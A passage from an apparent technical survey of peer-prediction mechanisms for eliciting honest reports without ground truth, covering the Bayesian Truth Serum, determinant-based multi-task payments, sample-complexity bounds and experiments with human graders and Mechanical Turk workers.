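| 10% | −0.83 | 0.16 |

For example, when the true share is 40%, "yes" scores ln(0.40/0.34) = 0.16 against a peer who has texted and ln(0.40/0.22) = 0.60 against one who hasn't. Since 60% of peers haven't, the average score is 0.42.

A driver who has texted expects a score of 0.8 × 0.42 − 0.2 × 0.83 = 0.17 if she answers "yes" and −0.12 if she answers "no". A driver who hasn't expects 0.02 if she answers "no" and −0.33 if she answers "yes". The first driver does best to say "yes" even though she expects only 34% of the others to say it, because she expects them to predict just 26% on average. The second driver expects 78% to say "no" and the others to predict 75%. Each driver treats her own experience as evidence about everyone else, so she thinks her answer is more common than the others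 realise.

The prediction score rewards honest forecasts. In a large group, a respondent can't noticeably change the share who give an answer, so the prediction score is a logarithmic score for her forecast. The driver who has texted maximizes her expected score by predicting 34%, and predicting 22% would lower it by about 0.04.

### Why honesty is optimal under the serum

Let *W* be the true distribution of signals in the population, which in the example is either 40% or 10% "yes". Let *S* be the respondent's signal and *P* her peer's. Prelec's method assumes that people's signals are independent once *W* is fixed, and that the group is so large that honest answers reveal *W*.

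If the others are honest, the share who give an answer *r* is Pr[*r* | *W*], and the peer's prediction for it is Pr[*r* | *P*]. By independence, Pr[*r* | *W*] is the same as Pr[*r* | *W*, *P*]. Bayes' rule then turns the ratio inside the information score around:

Pr[*r* | *W*, *P*] / Pr[*r* | *P*] = Pr[*W* | *r*, *P*] / Pr[*W* | *P*].

The logarithm of the right side is the score for forecasting *W* from the respondent's answer and the peer's signal, minus the score for forecasting it from the peer's signal alone. She can't affect the second forecast. The first forecast's expected score is highest when she reports her true signal, because the logarithmic score is proper. This argument adapts Schoenebeck and Yu's proof for their own mechanism, and it explains how a question about someone's own behaviour can work like a forecast.

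Averaging the logarithm over honest respondents gives

E[ ln( Pr[*S* | *W*, *P*] / Pr[*S* | *P*] ) ] = I(*W*; *S* | *P*).

This is part of Kong and Schoenebeck's Lemma 7.9. The right side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much a respondent's signal reveals about the population to someone who already knows the peer's signal. In the texting survey it is 0.056 nats. Swapping the respondent and the peer gives the average prediction score, −0.056.

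The data processing inequality then shows that no other equilibrium has a higher average information score.

1. In any equilibrium, the prediction score leads people to forecast the reports that others will actually send, honest or not.
2. Let *R* be the report of a respondent picked at random and *V* the distribution of all reports. By the same calculation as before, the average information score is I(*V*; *R* | *P*).
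3. In a very large group, *W* and the respondents' strategies determine *V*. So *V* can't carry more information about *R* than *W* does, and I(*V*; *R* | *P*) ≤ I(*W*; *R* | *P*).
4. *R* is a garbling of a respondent's signal, so I(*W*; *R* | *P*) ≤ I(*W*; *S* | *P*).

If all the drivers say "no", they also all predict 100% "no", so both scores are ln 1 = 0. The collusion that paid 0.42 under the shifted peer-prediction method now pays less than honesty. If everyone swaps the two answers, they still earn the same as they would for honesty, because they swap their predictions as well.

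The factor α has to be above one because the average prediction score cancels the average information score in every equilibrium. With α = 1, the total would be zero whether people were honest or not. With α = 2, honest drivers receive an average of 0.056, and drivers who all say "no" receive nothing.

Kong and Schoenebeck also consider replacing the logarithm in the information score with another convex function. The honest outcome still has the highest average information score, but honesty may no longer be an equilibrium.

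### What the serum requires

The payer doesn't need to know that the share of texting drivers is either 40% or 10%, but the respondents have to agree that it is. Suppose one driver who has texted has also read a reliable study that puts the share at 10%, and the others haven't. She expects −0.83 from saying "yes" and 0.16 from saying "no", so she denies having texted. The serum works only if her own answer is the only relevant thing she knows that the others don't. That is a strong assumption for a survey on a topic that some respondents have read about and others have never considered.

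The group also has to be large. With ten other respondents, a driver who has texted thinks there is a 7% chance that none of them will say "yes". The share in her information score would then be zero, and the score would be minus infinity. Even when no share is zero, a handful of answers is too few to determine *W*, which the proof assumes is known.

Later mechanisms needed fewer people. According to Frongillo and Witkowski, the Robust Bayesian Truth Serum makes honesty optimal with as few as two respondents for yes-or-no questions and three for those with more answers. Schoenebeck and Yu point out that this line of work no longer guaranteed that the honest equilibrium pays the most. Kong and Schoenebeck's Disagreement Mechanism restored that guarantee for a group of about six, but only compared with equilibria in which everyone uses the same strategy, and it requires respondents who are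 alike.

Denying having texted lowers a driver's expected information score by only about 0.30. With α = 2 and a dollar per point, that is 59 cents. If she would pay more than this to avoid admitting it, the payer has to increase the payments, just as he would for a forecaster with an outside interest.

### Three people with different roles

Schoenebeck and Yu show that three people are enough, and that they need not have similar tastes. Suppose Alice, Bob and Chloe have all read the same essay. Bob and Chloe report whether they found it good. Alice predicts Bob's verdict, sees Chloe's, and then predicts Bob's again. In one of Schoenebeck and Yu's two mechanisms, called Target Differential Peer Prediction, the payments are these:

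| Person | Payment |
|---|---|
| Alice, the expert | Logarithmic scores of both predictions, added together |
| Bob, the target | Score of the second prediction minus score of the first |
| Chloe, the source | Minus twice the score of the first prediction |

Chloe's report doesn't affect her own payment when she is the source. The payer therefore waits until both have reported, then randomly makes one the source and the other the target, so that both have a reason to be honest.

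For example, suppose the essay is equally likely to be good or bad and each reader independently judges it correctly with probability 0.8. If Alice thinks it is good, she first puts the probability that Bob will say "good" at 0.68. She raises this to 0.76 if Chloe says "good" and lowers it to 0.50 if Chloe says "bad". When Chloe agrees with Alice, Bob receives ln(0.76/0.68), or about 0.12, for saying "good" and loses 0.31 for saying "bad". When Chloe disagrees, he loses 0.31 for "good" and receives 0.45 for "bad".

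Bob doesn't know what the other two think. If he found the essay good, he expects 0.03 from saying so and −0.12 from lying, for the same reason as in the serum. By Bayes' rule, the ratio of Alice's two predictions for Bob's report equals the ratio of two predictions for Chloe's report, one made with Bob's verdict and one without it, so Bob is in effect forecasting Chloe's report. Schoenebeck and Yu recast the serum as the special case in which everybody else in a very large group takes Chloe's place.

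The three payments add up to twice the improvement in Alice's predictions. On average this is twice the conditional mutual information between Bob's and Chloe's reports given Alice's signal, so the data processing inequality again limits the total payment in any other equilibrium. If Bob and Chloe always say "good", Alice predicts this with certainty both times and everyone gets nothing. Schoenebeck and Yu prove that the group earns strictly more by reporting honestly than in any equilibrium that isn't a relabelling of honest reporting. They assume that each person's signal adds something to what either of the others could infer from the third.

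Bob's payment needs the logarithm because Bayes' rule swaps the roles of Bob and Chloe only inside a ratio. Schoenebeck and Yu give an example with three possible signals in which the quadratic score pays Bob an average of 0.0878 for honesty and 0.0990 for reporting "2" whenever he sees "1". Their other mechanism rewards Chloe for improving Alice's prediction of Bob. Honesty is an equilibrium there under any strictly proper score, but they need the logarithm to show that it pays the most in total.

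The two rounds are inconvenient if the three people aren't available at the same time. If there are finitely many possible reports, the payer can ask Alice for a single prediction instead. At random, he either asks for the first prediction or gives her a made-up report from Chloe and asks what she would predict if it were real. He counts the second kind of prediction only if Chloe's actual report matches the made-up one.

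The mechanism suits essays and academic papers better than methods that learn the probabilities from many items, because Alice can take the particular item into account. She may realise that a good paper on an unfashionable topic will get a low mark from Bob, which frequencies across all papers wouldn't show. Schoenebeck and Yu also suggest replacing her with a learning algorithm, so that people would only have to report their verdicts. To give Bob an incentive to be truthful, the algorithm's second prediction has to be better than its first, and it can use any number of other reports. But an algorithm that isn't given the paper itself wouldn't account for the unfashionable topic either.

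All three people must still share a prior, and Alice has to know whose verdict she is predicting. The incentive to read the essay can also be weak, and Schoenebeck and Yu's proof doesn't address this because it takes the signals as given. In the example, Bob expects to gain 0.034 points by reading the essay and reporting honestly, and to lose 0.042 points by saying "good" without reading it. If reading takes $5 worth of his time, the payer must offer about $65 per point. At that rate, an honest Bob could gain $29 or lose $20 on a single essay.

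## A few items: how many answers a guarantee needs

If a teacher gives each student six essays to grade, six answers are too few to show how often two graders agree by chance. If he uses so few answers to estimate how much information two graders share, the error in his estimate can lead him to reward bad grading.

With two items, as an earlier example showed, a rater can earn more than she would by reporting honestly if she calls one good and the other bad without looking. She can gain from dishonesty even if she uses the same strategy on every item. Suppose two raters each find 90% of items good. Both find an item good with probability 0.84 and bad with probability 0.04, and each kind of disagreement has probability 0.06. Their signals share 0.12 units of total-variation information. The payment computed from two items is again 1 when each rater gives one verdict of each kind and zero otherwise.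 If her peer is honest, a rater's expected payment is 0.074 for honest reporting and 0.09 for tossing a coin for each item, because a coin produces one verdict of each kind more often than her signals do.

More items shrink this error without removing it. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) notes that the f-mutual information mechanism is for this reason truthful only in the limit of infinitely many items. A better estimate can't remove the error either. The probability of any particular list of *k* pairs of verdicts is a product of *k* entries of the joint table, so the expected payment is a polynomial of degree at most *k* in those entries. Shannon's measure contains logarithms and total variation contains absolute values, so neither is a polynomial. A payer who wants exact incentives from a few items needs a measure that is a polynomial in the entries of the joint table.

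### A payment made from determinants

Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, found one in the determinant of the joint table *U*. With two verdicts this is

det *U* = Pr[good, good] · Pr[bad, bad] − Pr[good, bad] · Pr[bad, good].

It is zero when the reports are independent. In the two-rater table it is 0.16 − 0.01 = 0.15.

A rater's strategy multiplies the table by a matrix, and the determinant of a product is the product of the determinants. If she says "good" with probability *a* after seeing good and *b* after seeing bad, her strategy has determinant *a* − *b*, which lies between −1 and 1. If she calls every good item good and half of the bad items good, this factor is 0.5, and the determinant of the reports falls to 0.075. Always saying "good" gives a factor of zero, and swapping the labels gives −1. With more than two answers,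 the absolute value of the factor is the volume of a slanted box whose edges are the rows of her strategy. Each row of probabilities has length at most one, so the volume is at most one, and it equals one only when her strategy permutes the answers.

Paying the determinant itself would be unsafe. If her peer swaps the labels the determinant is negative, and she would do better to swap as well. (Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule has this weakness, since its average payment is twice the determinant.) Kong therefore pays for the square. Honesty then maximises a rater's payment whatever her peer does, and no pair of strategies pays more than two honest ones. To estimate the square, the payer

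1. divides the shared items into two batches,
2. counts how often each pair of verdicts occurs in each batch, which gives two tables *M*₁ and *M*₂, and
3. pays det *M*₁ × det *M*₂.

The number of good–good items in a batch times the number of bad–bad items equals the number of pairs that take one item from each group. No item belongs to both groups, so each pair consists of two different items, whose verdicts are independent. A batch of *n* items has *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs, and each adds det *U* on average once the disagreements are subtracted, so the determinant of the counts averages *n*(*n* − 1) det *U*. Because the two batches share no items, the average of the product of their determinants is the product of the averages, a fixed multiple of (det *U*)². Squaring the determinant of a single batch would not work, since with two items from the two-rater table that square averages 0.34,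 while the square of the average is 0.09.

With *C* possible answers, each term of the determinant multiplies *C* different cells, so the determinant is always zero for a batch of fewer than *C* items. The payer needs two batches, so 2*C* items in all, or four for yes-or-no questions and ten for five-star ratings.

Here is one payment worked out from eight items, with the first four as one batch and the last four as the other:

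| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rater | good | good | bad | good | good | bad | bad | bad |
| Second rater | good | good | bad | bad | good | bad | bad | good |

The first batch has two good–good items, one bad–bad item and one disagreement, so its determinant is 2 × 1 − 1 × 0 = 2. The second has one good–good item, two bad–bad items and one disagreement in the opposite direction. Its determinant is also 2, so each rater receives 4. If the first rater had called item 3 good, the first determinant and the payment would both have been zero. If she had swapped every label, both determinants would have been −2 and the payment would still have been 4. Over many such sets, honest raters from the two-rater table average 144 × 0.0225 = 3.24, and a rater who calls half of the bad items good averages 0.81.

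The rule also removes the gain from merging grades. In the three-grade table, where graders often confuse good essays with excellent ones, the determinant is 0.00625, and it drops to zero if either grader stops using "excellent". But the reward for honesty is tiny. With six essays, an honest grader wins a dollar with probability 0.0055, loses one with probability 0.0041 and otherwise gets nothing, so she expects about a seventh of a cent. The payer would have to raise the stakes from one dollar to about $711 for her to expect a dollar.

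Kong also uses the payments to rank raters. Suppose items are equally likely to be good or bad, and three raters with independent errors are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. Their average payments are in the ratio 208:180:100, which ranks the raters correctly even though nobody knows the true answers. Over a few items, chance can easily reverse this order.

### How much the payments vary

The payment depends on how the items are split into batches, which is arbitrary. In *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026) therefore average the payment over every order of the items. They prove that, for a given number of items, the result has the smallest variance of any payment with the same expected value. With four items and two verdicts, the payer can scale the rule so that the average payment is 1 for the best possible pair of raters. The payer then pays 8/3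 if both raters call the same two items good and the other two bad, or if each of the two kinds of disagreement occurs twice. The payer charges 4/3 if all four combinations of verdicts occur once each, and pays nothing otherwise.

On this scale, honest raters from the two-rater table average 0.36 for any number of items. The standard deviation of the payment is as follows:

| Items | Two fixed batches | Averaged over all orders |
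|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.31 | 1.02 |
| 8 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Averaging helps most when items are scarce, but even with 100 items, the standard deviation is more than a quarter of the payment. Aznag and colleagues also save items by stopping early. If the first three items all receive the same pair of verdicts, the payment is zero whatever the verdicts on a fourth, so the payer doesn't need to ask for them.

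An honest rater can also lose money under the four-item rule. She has a 4% chance of being charged, while a rater who calls everything good always gets zero. Someone who wants above all to avoid a loss may prefer to call everything good. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* proposes a stricter requirement than a high average score, which is that honesty should give a rater at least as good a chance of exceeding any given score as any other strategy would. The determinant mechanism doesn't meet this requirement. The paper's alternative, enforced agreement, discourages deviations by having the mechanism randomly flip some of a rater's answers.

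### Why no exact rule needs fewer items

Aznag and colleagues show that with two possible verdicts, the payer needs at least four items. They require the payment to average zero when the reports are independent. The average can then never be negative, since otherwise a rater would do better by reporting at random. The average payment is a polynomial in the entries of the table, with degree at most the number of items. The independent tables are those with determinant zero, so a polynomial that is zero on all of them must contain the determinant as a factor. Because the determinant changes sign at zero, a single factor would make the average payment negative on one side. The polynomial must therefore contain the determinant squared, which has degree four. With three items, the average payment is always zero. With four or five, Kong's measure is the only one available, apart from its scale.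 With six, there are others, such as one that pays somewhat more when one verdict is more common than the other.

*Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (Kong, 2026) extends the bound to any number of answers. If both raters choose from *C* answers, 2*C* items are necessary as well as sufficient. The paper also proves that an exact rule of this kind pays nothing on average if a rater leaves one of the *C* answers unused. For example, a grader with three grades available would earn nothing on average if no work ever deserved a "fail".

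1. She could randomly relabel a small share of her "good" verdicts as "fail". Merging the two grades would undo this. Since neither step can raise the payment, neither changes it.
2. Starting from this relabelled table, shift a little probability between "good" and "fail" while holding the peer's verdict fixed. Merging still recovers the original table, so a shift in either direction can't lower the payment. Its slope in that direction is zero.
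3. The slope of a polynomial changes continuously, so it is still zero when the relabelled share shrinks to nothing. The same holds for "excellent" and "fail", and so shifting probability between "good" and "excellent" doesn't change the payment either.
4. Shift all of it. The grader now gives everything the same grade, which pays zero, so the payment was zero from the start.

Shannon information escapes because the slope of a logarithm is not continuous at zero.

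The result causes a problem when the raters use different scales. If one gives one to five stars and the other a thumbs up or down, every joint table is a garbling of one in which the first rater uses only two of her five answers, so her average payment is always zero. The payer can avoid this by giving both raters the same list of answers and leaving out grades that nobody will need.

He could also settle for ruling out fewer lies. Kong describes a four-item payment that works with any two lists of answers. Its average is the sum of the squared differences between the joint table and the table that independence would give. No rater gains by relabelling, by reporting at random or by mixing the two, but a rater can gain by merging grades. In the three-grade table, an honest grader earns 0.143 on average under this payment, while one who drops "excellent" when the other grader is honest earns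 0.188.

Another option is to let the number of items vary. Aznag and colleagues show that no payment based on a fixed number of items can equal, in expectation, a mutual information built from a scoring rule, but a simple procedure with a variable number can do so for the quadratic score. The payer notes the rater's verdict on the first item and keeps asking about new items until she gives that verdict again. He pays her a dollar if the peer's verdicts on the first and last items match, and takes back a dollar if the peer's verdicts on the first two items match. In the two-rater table, she expects $0.68 − $0.50 = $0.18, the Bregman mutual information, after three items on average. In the three-grade table, she expects 38.5 cents after four items on average, compared with a seventh of a cent from six items under the determinant rule.

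This payment guards only against garbling by the rater herself, so a peer can still raise it by garbling. A faster version needs fewer than three items on average but is easier to exploit. It pays the rater more the longer she takes to repeat a verdict, so she can raise her pay by giving other verdicts for as long as she is willing.

### Raters who see the whole batch

Kong's guarantee assumes that a rater applies the same strategy to each item separately. But students who receive all their essays to grade at once may decide to fail exactly one of them. *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism* (Frongillo, 2026) shows that honesty is still a best response when raters can use such strategies, provided the peer treats each item separately.

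Four items make two batches of two. If the rater found one item in a batch good and the other bad, the determinant of the two-rater table for that batch averages 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 when she reports honestly and −0.6 when she reverses the labels. If both items looked the same to her, it averages zero whatever she reports. She therefore can't do better than being honest in both batches or reversing the labels in both. With three or more possible answers, other strategies also tie with honesty. For example, she could rotate three grades in one batch and report honestly in the other, which would give the payer mislabelled reports without lowering her average payment.

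The guarantee fails if the peer doesn't treat items separately. If both raters follow the pattern good, bad, good, bad without looking at the items, Kong's unscaled payment is 1 every time, while honest raters average 0.09. As with the larger mechanisms, showing each rater the items in her own random order prevents them from coordinating on such a pattern.

Raters also often know more than they can report. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) studies raters whose impressions vary along a scale but who must answer yes or no. For several well-known mechanisms, most equilibria of the usual two-signal model no longer hold. Under the determinant rule, for example, they fail because a grader may find both essays in a batch good but one clearly better. Her peer is then more likely to approve of the better one, so calling the weaker essay bad gives a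 determinant with a positive average, while two honest "good" verdicts give zero.

### Measuring information by volume

The determinant can be the same for a careless rater as for a careful one. *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (Kong, 2022) gives the example of a rater who can choose how hard to work. With little effort she misjudges 40% of the good items and none of the bad, and with ten times as much she misjudges 20% of each. Both choices multiply the determinant by 0.6, so if she is paid by the determinant, she will choose the one that takes less effort.

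Kong's volume mutual information lets the payer treat them differently. It measures a joint table by the volume of all the tables that a rater could produce from it by garbling. Every table she can produce from a garbled table can also be produced from the original, so garbling can't increase the volume. With two verdicts and the peer's behaviour fixed, the tables she can produce fill a parallelogram whose corners correspond to honest reporting, swapping the verdicts and the two constant reports. Its area is proportional to the original table's determinant.

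The payer may weight some parts of the parallelogram more heavily than others. Any nonnegative weights preserve the guarantee, and polynomial weights give payments that need only finitely many items. One of Kong's weightings, heaviest in the middle, gives a payment that uses eight items. If the peer makes no mistakes and half of the items are good, the hard-working rater earns about 9% more than the careless one, which is an improvement but hardly enough to cover ten times the effort.

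Kong finds that the dominantly truthful rule that best motivates effort pays a fixed sum if the reports are at least as informative as some target table, and nothing otherwise. This rule requires unlimited items, but a sequence of volume measures can approximate it as closely as the payer wants.

### Learning how to score agreement

The correlated agreement mechanism of Shnayder and colleagues is not dominantly truthful. It works like Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, except that two verdicts count as agreement if the pair occurs more often than it would if the verdicts were independent.

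The expected payment is the sum of *U* − *V* over the pairs that count, where *U* is the joint table and *V* is the table that independence would give. If the raters are honest, the pairs that count are exactly those with a positive difference. Other strategies only change which differences enter the sum, and no selection gives a larger sum than all the positive ones, so no combination of strategies pays more than honesty. But some pay the same, and a rater whose peer swaps labels can earn more by swapping too than by reporting honestly.

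If the payer already knows which pairs go together, two items are enough. If he must learn this from the reports, he can guarantee only that honesty is within some ε of optimal, with probability 1 − δ. According to Kong, the number of items he needs grows as log(1/δ)/ε², so halving ε quadruples that number.

Schoenebeck and Yu (2020), in *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, extend this approach to any f-mutual information. It is convenient to write the measure as Σ *V* · Φ(*U*/*V*), where Φ(*a*) = *a* · *f*(1/*a*) is again convex. The convex conjugate of Φ is Φ\*(*k*), the largest value of *ka* − Φ(*a*) over all *a*. It follows that Φ(*a*) ≥ *ka* − Φ\*(*k*) for every *k*, with equality when *k* is the slope of Φ at *a*. Choosing a number *K* for each pair of verdicts and adding up gives

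Σ *V* · Φ(*U*/*V*) ≥ Σ *U* · *K* − Σ *V* · Φ\*(*K*).

The payer needs very few items to make the average payment equal the right side. He pays *K* for the two verdicts on a shared item and deducts Φ\*(*K*) for two verdicts on unrelated items. The highest average payment over all scoring functions *K* is the mutual information.

For Shannon information, Φ(*a*) = *a* ln *a*, Φ\*(*k*) = *e*^(*k* − 1), and the best *K* is 1 + ln(*U*/*V*). In the two-rater table, the payer gives 1.47 if the verdicts on the shared item match and 0.08 if they don't, and deducts 1.60 if the unrelated verdicts match and 0.40 if they don't. Honest raters average 0.193, which is exactly the Shannon information. A mistake in either direction about how often raters agree lowers that average. It falls to 0.167 if the payer has learned 70% instead of the correct 80%, and to 0.148 if he has learned 90%. Two raters who call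 everything good lose 0.13 under the correct scoring function, since their reports contain no information and the average payment can't exceed the information in the reports.

This limits the harm from learning with few items. Whatever strategy the raters use, their average payment can't exceed the information in their reports, which is no more than the information in their signals. If the learned function pays honest raters ε less than the information in their signals, lying can gain them at most ε. Frequencies computed from a few items give no such protection, as the example of the coin-tossing rater showed.

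The argument applies the convex geometry of the lone forecaster to the case where answers cannot be checked. The forecaster's report selected one of a family of straight lines, and an honest report selected the highest. When answers cannot be checked, each scoring function gives a payment that is linear in *U* and *V*, and the highest of these payments is the mutual information. The payer, rather than the person reporting, must now choose the right function. Raters gain nothing by misleading him, because they also earn the most when he learns the scoring function that suits honest reports.

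The method also works for answers that aren't chosen from a list. In Schoenebeck and Yu's example, drivers report their commuting times. If the payer can assume the times follow bell curves, he has only a few parameters to learn, so he needs far fewer reports than he would to learn the whole table.

The table below compares the mechanisms. The last column gives the standard deviation of an honest rater's payment as a multiple of its average, for the two-rater table:

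| Mechanism | Items needed | Guarantee | Prior knowledge needed | Relative spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information from frequencies | Unlimited | Honesty dominant in the limit | None | Tends to zero with more items |
| Correlated agreement, known pairs | 2 | No strategies pay more than honesty | Which verdicts go together | 2.1 with 3 items |
| Correlated agreement, learned pairs | In proportion to log(1/δ)/ε² | The same, within ε | None | About 2.1 if 3 items decide the payment |
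| Determinant, averaged over orders | 2*C* | Honesty dominant, and no strategies pay more | None | 2.8 with 4 items, 1.2 with 8 |
| Volume, Kong's example | 8 | Honesty dominant | None | 49 with 8 items |
| Learned scoring function (Shannon) | Depends on what must be learned | No strategies pay more than honesty, within ε | None, though a known family helps | 4.2 with 3 items, once learned |

The figure for the volume payment applies to the formula as Kong prints it, which usually pays nothing. Averaging over item order would reduce that figure. For good-or-bad verdicts on eight items, the determinant is the obvious choice. With five or more possible answers per item, it needs more than eight items and can pay very little, so a payer with plenty of earlier reports to learn from may do better with one of the approximate rules.

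### Which problems have a solution at all

In *The Limits of Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, Zheng, Yu and Chen (2021) ask whether any mechanism can work, given what the payer knows about the raters and what he wants to learn. They use power diagrams to characterise the problems that can be solved with payments that reward each item separately, as earlier work had done for a single question. For all other mechanisms, they give a necessary condition for a problem to be solvable.

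A second item can make a problem solvable. Suppose one rater has had a good experience and another a bad one, but both expect a peer to say "good" with probability 0.6. With one question, no payment can separate them. But suppose also that half of all verdicts are good in the first rater's population, and 70% are in the second's. With two items, the payer can use Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, under which each rater does best to say "good" exactly when she thinks her peer is more likely to call this item good than another. The first rater then says "good" and the second says "bad". The line where the two probabilities are equal divides the possible beliefs into two cells, one for each verdict. If the payer can't rule out raters with opposite tastes, however, someone with the second rater's beliefs might have had a good experience, so the cells no longer identify what she saw.

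Zheng, Yu and Chen also consider a payer who wants raters' probabilities about a truth that nobody will observe. Their condition implies that Kong and Schoenebeck's mechanisms for this setting already solve every problem that any mechanism could solve. This result limits only which populations a payer can handle, so other rules could still need fewer items or pay more predictably.

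## Peer prediction tried on human graders and annotators

Raters may report falsely even when honest reporting provably earns the most, because they misunderstand the payments or find an easier way to agree. Several researchers have therefore tested these payments on people, or on grades that people had already given.

### Trick or treat

Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014), in *Trick or Treat*, had 1,988 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers play a Halloween game. A group of children visit a house that is equally likely to be one of two types. One type gives each child M&M's with probability 0.2 and gummy bears otherwise, and the other gives M&M's with probability 0.7. Each child sees only her own candy. A clown then asks each child what she got and pays her based on her claim and the others' claims. Groups of three or four played 20 or 30 rounds together. They couldn't talk, but they saw a summary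 of earlier claims. Each player's bonus was her average payment per round.

The first payment rule compared each player with one other. It paid $1.50 if both said "M&M's", $1.20 if both said "gummy bears", and 10 or 30 cents if they differed. A player who got M&M's and had honest partners could expect 92 cents from saying so and 67 cents from lying, so honesty was an equilibrium. But if everyone in a group always said "M&M's", each player earned $1.50 every round. The second rule paid $1.50 for either match. The third and fourth compared each player with three others, which let the payer make unanimous claims less profitable than honest ones.

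| Rule | Payment if all claims are the same | Average payment if all are honest | Games that settled on uninformative claims | Games that settled on honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $1.50 or $1.20 | $0.91 | About 46% on "M&M's" | 5% at most |
| Second | $1.50 | $0.98 | 36% on "gummy bears" | Under 4% |
| Third | $0.80 | $0.90 | About 11% on random claims, under 5% on a three-to-one split | None |
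| Fourth | $0.15 | $0.50 | Under 2% on "M&M's" | None |

The third and fourth rules stopped most groups from coordinating, but players did not settle on honest reporting in any of the 206 games under these rules. The fourth rule gave them little reason to be honest. A player who got gummy bears and had three honest partners could expect 39 cents for reporting gummy bears and 37 cents for claiming M&M's. By the end, 26% of players under this rule claimed M&M's regardless of what they got.

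Gao, Mao and colleagues also ran 411 games in which a single player received 90 cents a round whatever she claimed. Two thirds of these players were honest in every round, compared with 15 to 20% under the first, third and fourth rules. Paying by peer prediction seems to have made people less honest. But the comparison favours flat pay, because players learned which candy they had without any effort, so lying saved no work. Playing alone, without seeing anyone else's claims, may also explain part of the difference. Gao, Mao and colleagues suggest that peer prediction may be better suited to tasks where honesty takes much more effort than strategic reporting.

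### Quizzes, polls and online courses

Other trials have had mixed results. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) lists three earlier studies in which people reported truthfully, including a survey of psychologists about questionable research practices, which used the Bayesian Truth Serum. *Swissnoise* (Garcin and Faltings, 2014) compared peer prediction with prediction markets on an online polling platform and found that the two could perform similarly.

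*Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* (Burrell and Schoenebeck, 2021) describes a trial in an artificial intelligence course at EPFL, a Swiss university, where students graded quizzes for extra credit. Students whose credit came from a peer-prediction rule graded more accurately than those under simpler rules. The trial didn't establish whether they had worked harder or just reported more honestly.

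*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reports that in a 2020 randomised trial of long-term forecasting, the workers in every group had a larger average error than someone guessing at random. Their forecasts are therefore poor evidence for or against any payment rule.

Shnayder and Parkes (2016), in *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, simulated several payment rules on three million peer assessments from edX, an online course platform, without paying any graders. Rewards varied least under the correlated agreement mechanism. But under every rule, effort raised a grader's reward only slightly because graders disagreed so often.

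Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule rewards careful grading less when careful graders often disagree. Suppose half of the essays deserve a pass and two graders make independent mistakes. If each is right 90% of the time, the rule pays a careful grader an average of 32 cents more than one who tosses a coin. If each is right only 60% of the time, the difference is 2 cents, so the payer must offer 16 times as much to give graders the same incentive to read the essay.

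### Essays judged by their length

Graders who agree to call long essays good and short ones bad can earn more than honest graders. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown generalize this into an argument against any rule that uses only the raters' reports, without knowledge of the population.

1. Such a rule makes honesty an equilibrium in various populations, and the payer doesn't know which one he faces.
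2. Take a population in which honest judgements of quality are an equilibrium. The essays may also have a feature that graders can see without effort, such as their length, and graders' impressions of that feature may follow the same pattern of agreement as their judgements of quality.
3. If all of them report the cheap feature, the payer receives the same distribution of reports as before and pays the same. This is also an equilibrium, for the same reason that honesty was.
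4. The graders have saved themselves the work of reading, so all of them are better off than if they had been honest.

Every rule of this kind therefore fails in some population. As with swapped labels, the payer can't distinguish two kinds of behaviour using the reports alone, but here the dishonest reports are useless to him and take the graders less effort.

A teacher can break the tie by comparing some of the grades with his own. For the essays he doesn't check, he could base pay on peer prediction or pay a flat amount. Peer prediction looks like the better choice because it uses more reports.

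Suppose that half of the essays are long, that length has nothing to do with quality, and that reading an essay costs a grader 5 cents. The teacher's verdicts agree with a careful grader's as often as the second rater's agree with the first's in the two-rater table. He pays for agreement beyond chance by Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, which gives an honest grader 30 cents on average. If he checks a share *p* of the essays, each grader's expected gain per essay, leaving out the flat amount, is as follows:

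| What the graders do | Checks and flat pay | Checks and peer prediction |
|---|---|---|
| All read and report honestly | 0.30*p* − 0.05 | 0.25 |
| All go by length | 0 | 0.50(1 − *p*) |

With flat pay, honesty is better if the teacher checks more than one essay in six, and it is then a dominant strategy because no grader's pay depends on what the others do. With peer prediction, he must check more than half of the essays for honest graders to earn more than those who grade by length, and more than 69% to stop grading by length from being an equilibrium.

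Higher payments don't solve the problem. If the teacher multiplies all payments by ten, he needs to check only 1.7% of the essays with flat pay, but still 41% with peer prediction, because the reward for following the group and grading by length also grows.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that checks combined with flat pay never need a higher checking rate than checks combined with any peer-prediction rule they knew of that works without prior knowledge. The proof assumes that the feature graders can observe with little effort divides the items evenly and looks the same to every grader. They also report that a grading system of this kind worked well over three years in a large class.

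### Ways around the cheap cue

The comparison depends on what the teacher wants from peer prediction. He wants honesty to pay more than the length equilibrium, which requires many checks. If he only wanted honesty to be an equilibrium, he would need no checks in this example, since a grader with honest peers earns 30 cents for 5 cents' worth of reading. He might accept this if he were confident that the graders wouldn't coordinate on length. Strangers who never see each other's grades may find coordination harder than the Halloween players did, but length is an obvious choice.

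The teacher can also do better by being more likely to check some grades than others. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown describe a scheme by de Alfaro and colleagues that arranges students in a tree. The teacher checks the grades given by students at the top and uses peer prediction to reward those in each lower layer. The top students have a reason to be honest, which gives the next layer a reason to be honest, and so on down the tree, so honesty is the only equilibrium. But each student has to know which layer she is in, and the scheme treats students differently.

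Another approach is to ask graders what judgement the superficial cue would suggest. *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (2018) proposes that a grader report her own evaluation and, if she wishes, predict what someone who made less effort would say. It assumes that careful graders know what careless ones would think. For example, someone who has read a long but empty essay might guess that it will impress others. Without such a question, an expert who expects non-experts to disagree with her may withhold her better judgement.

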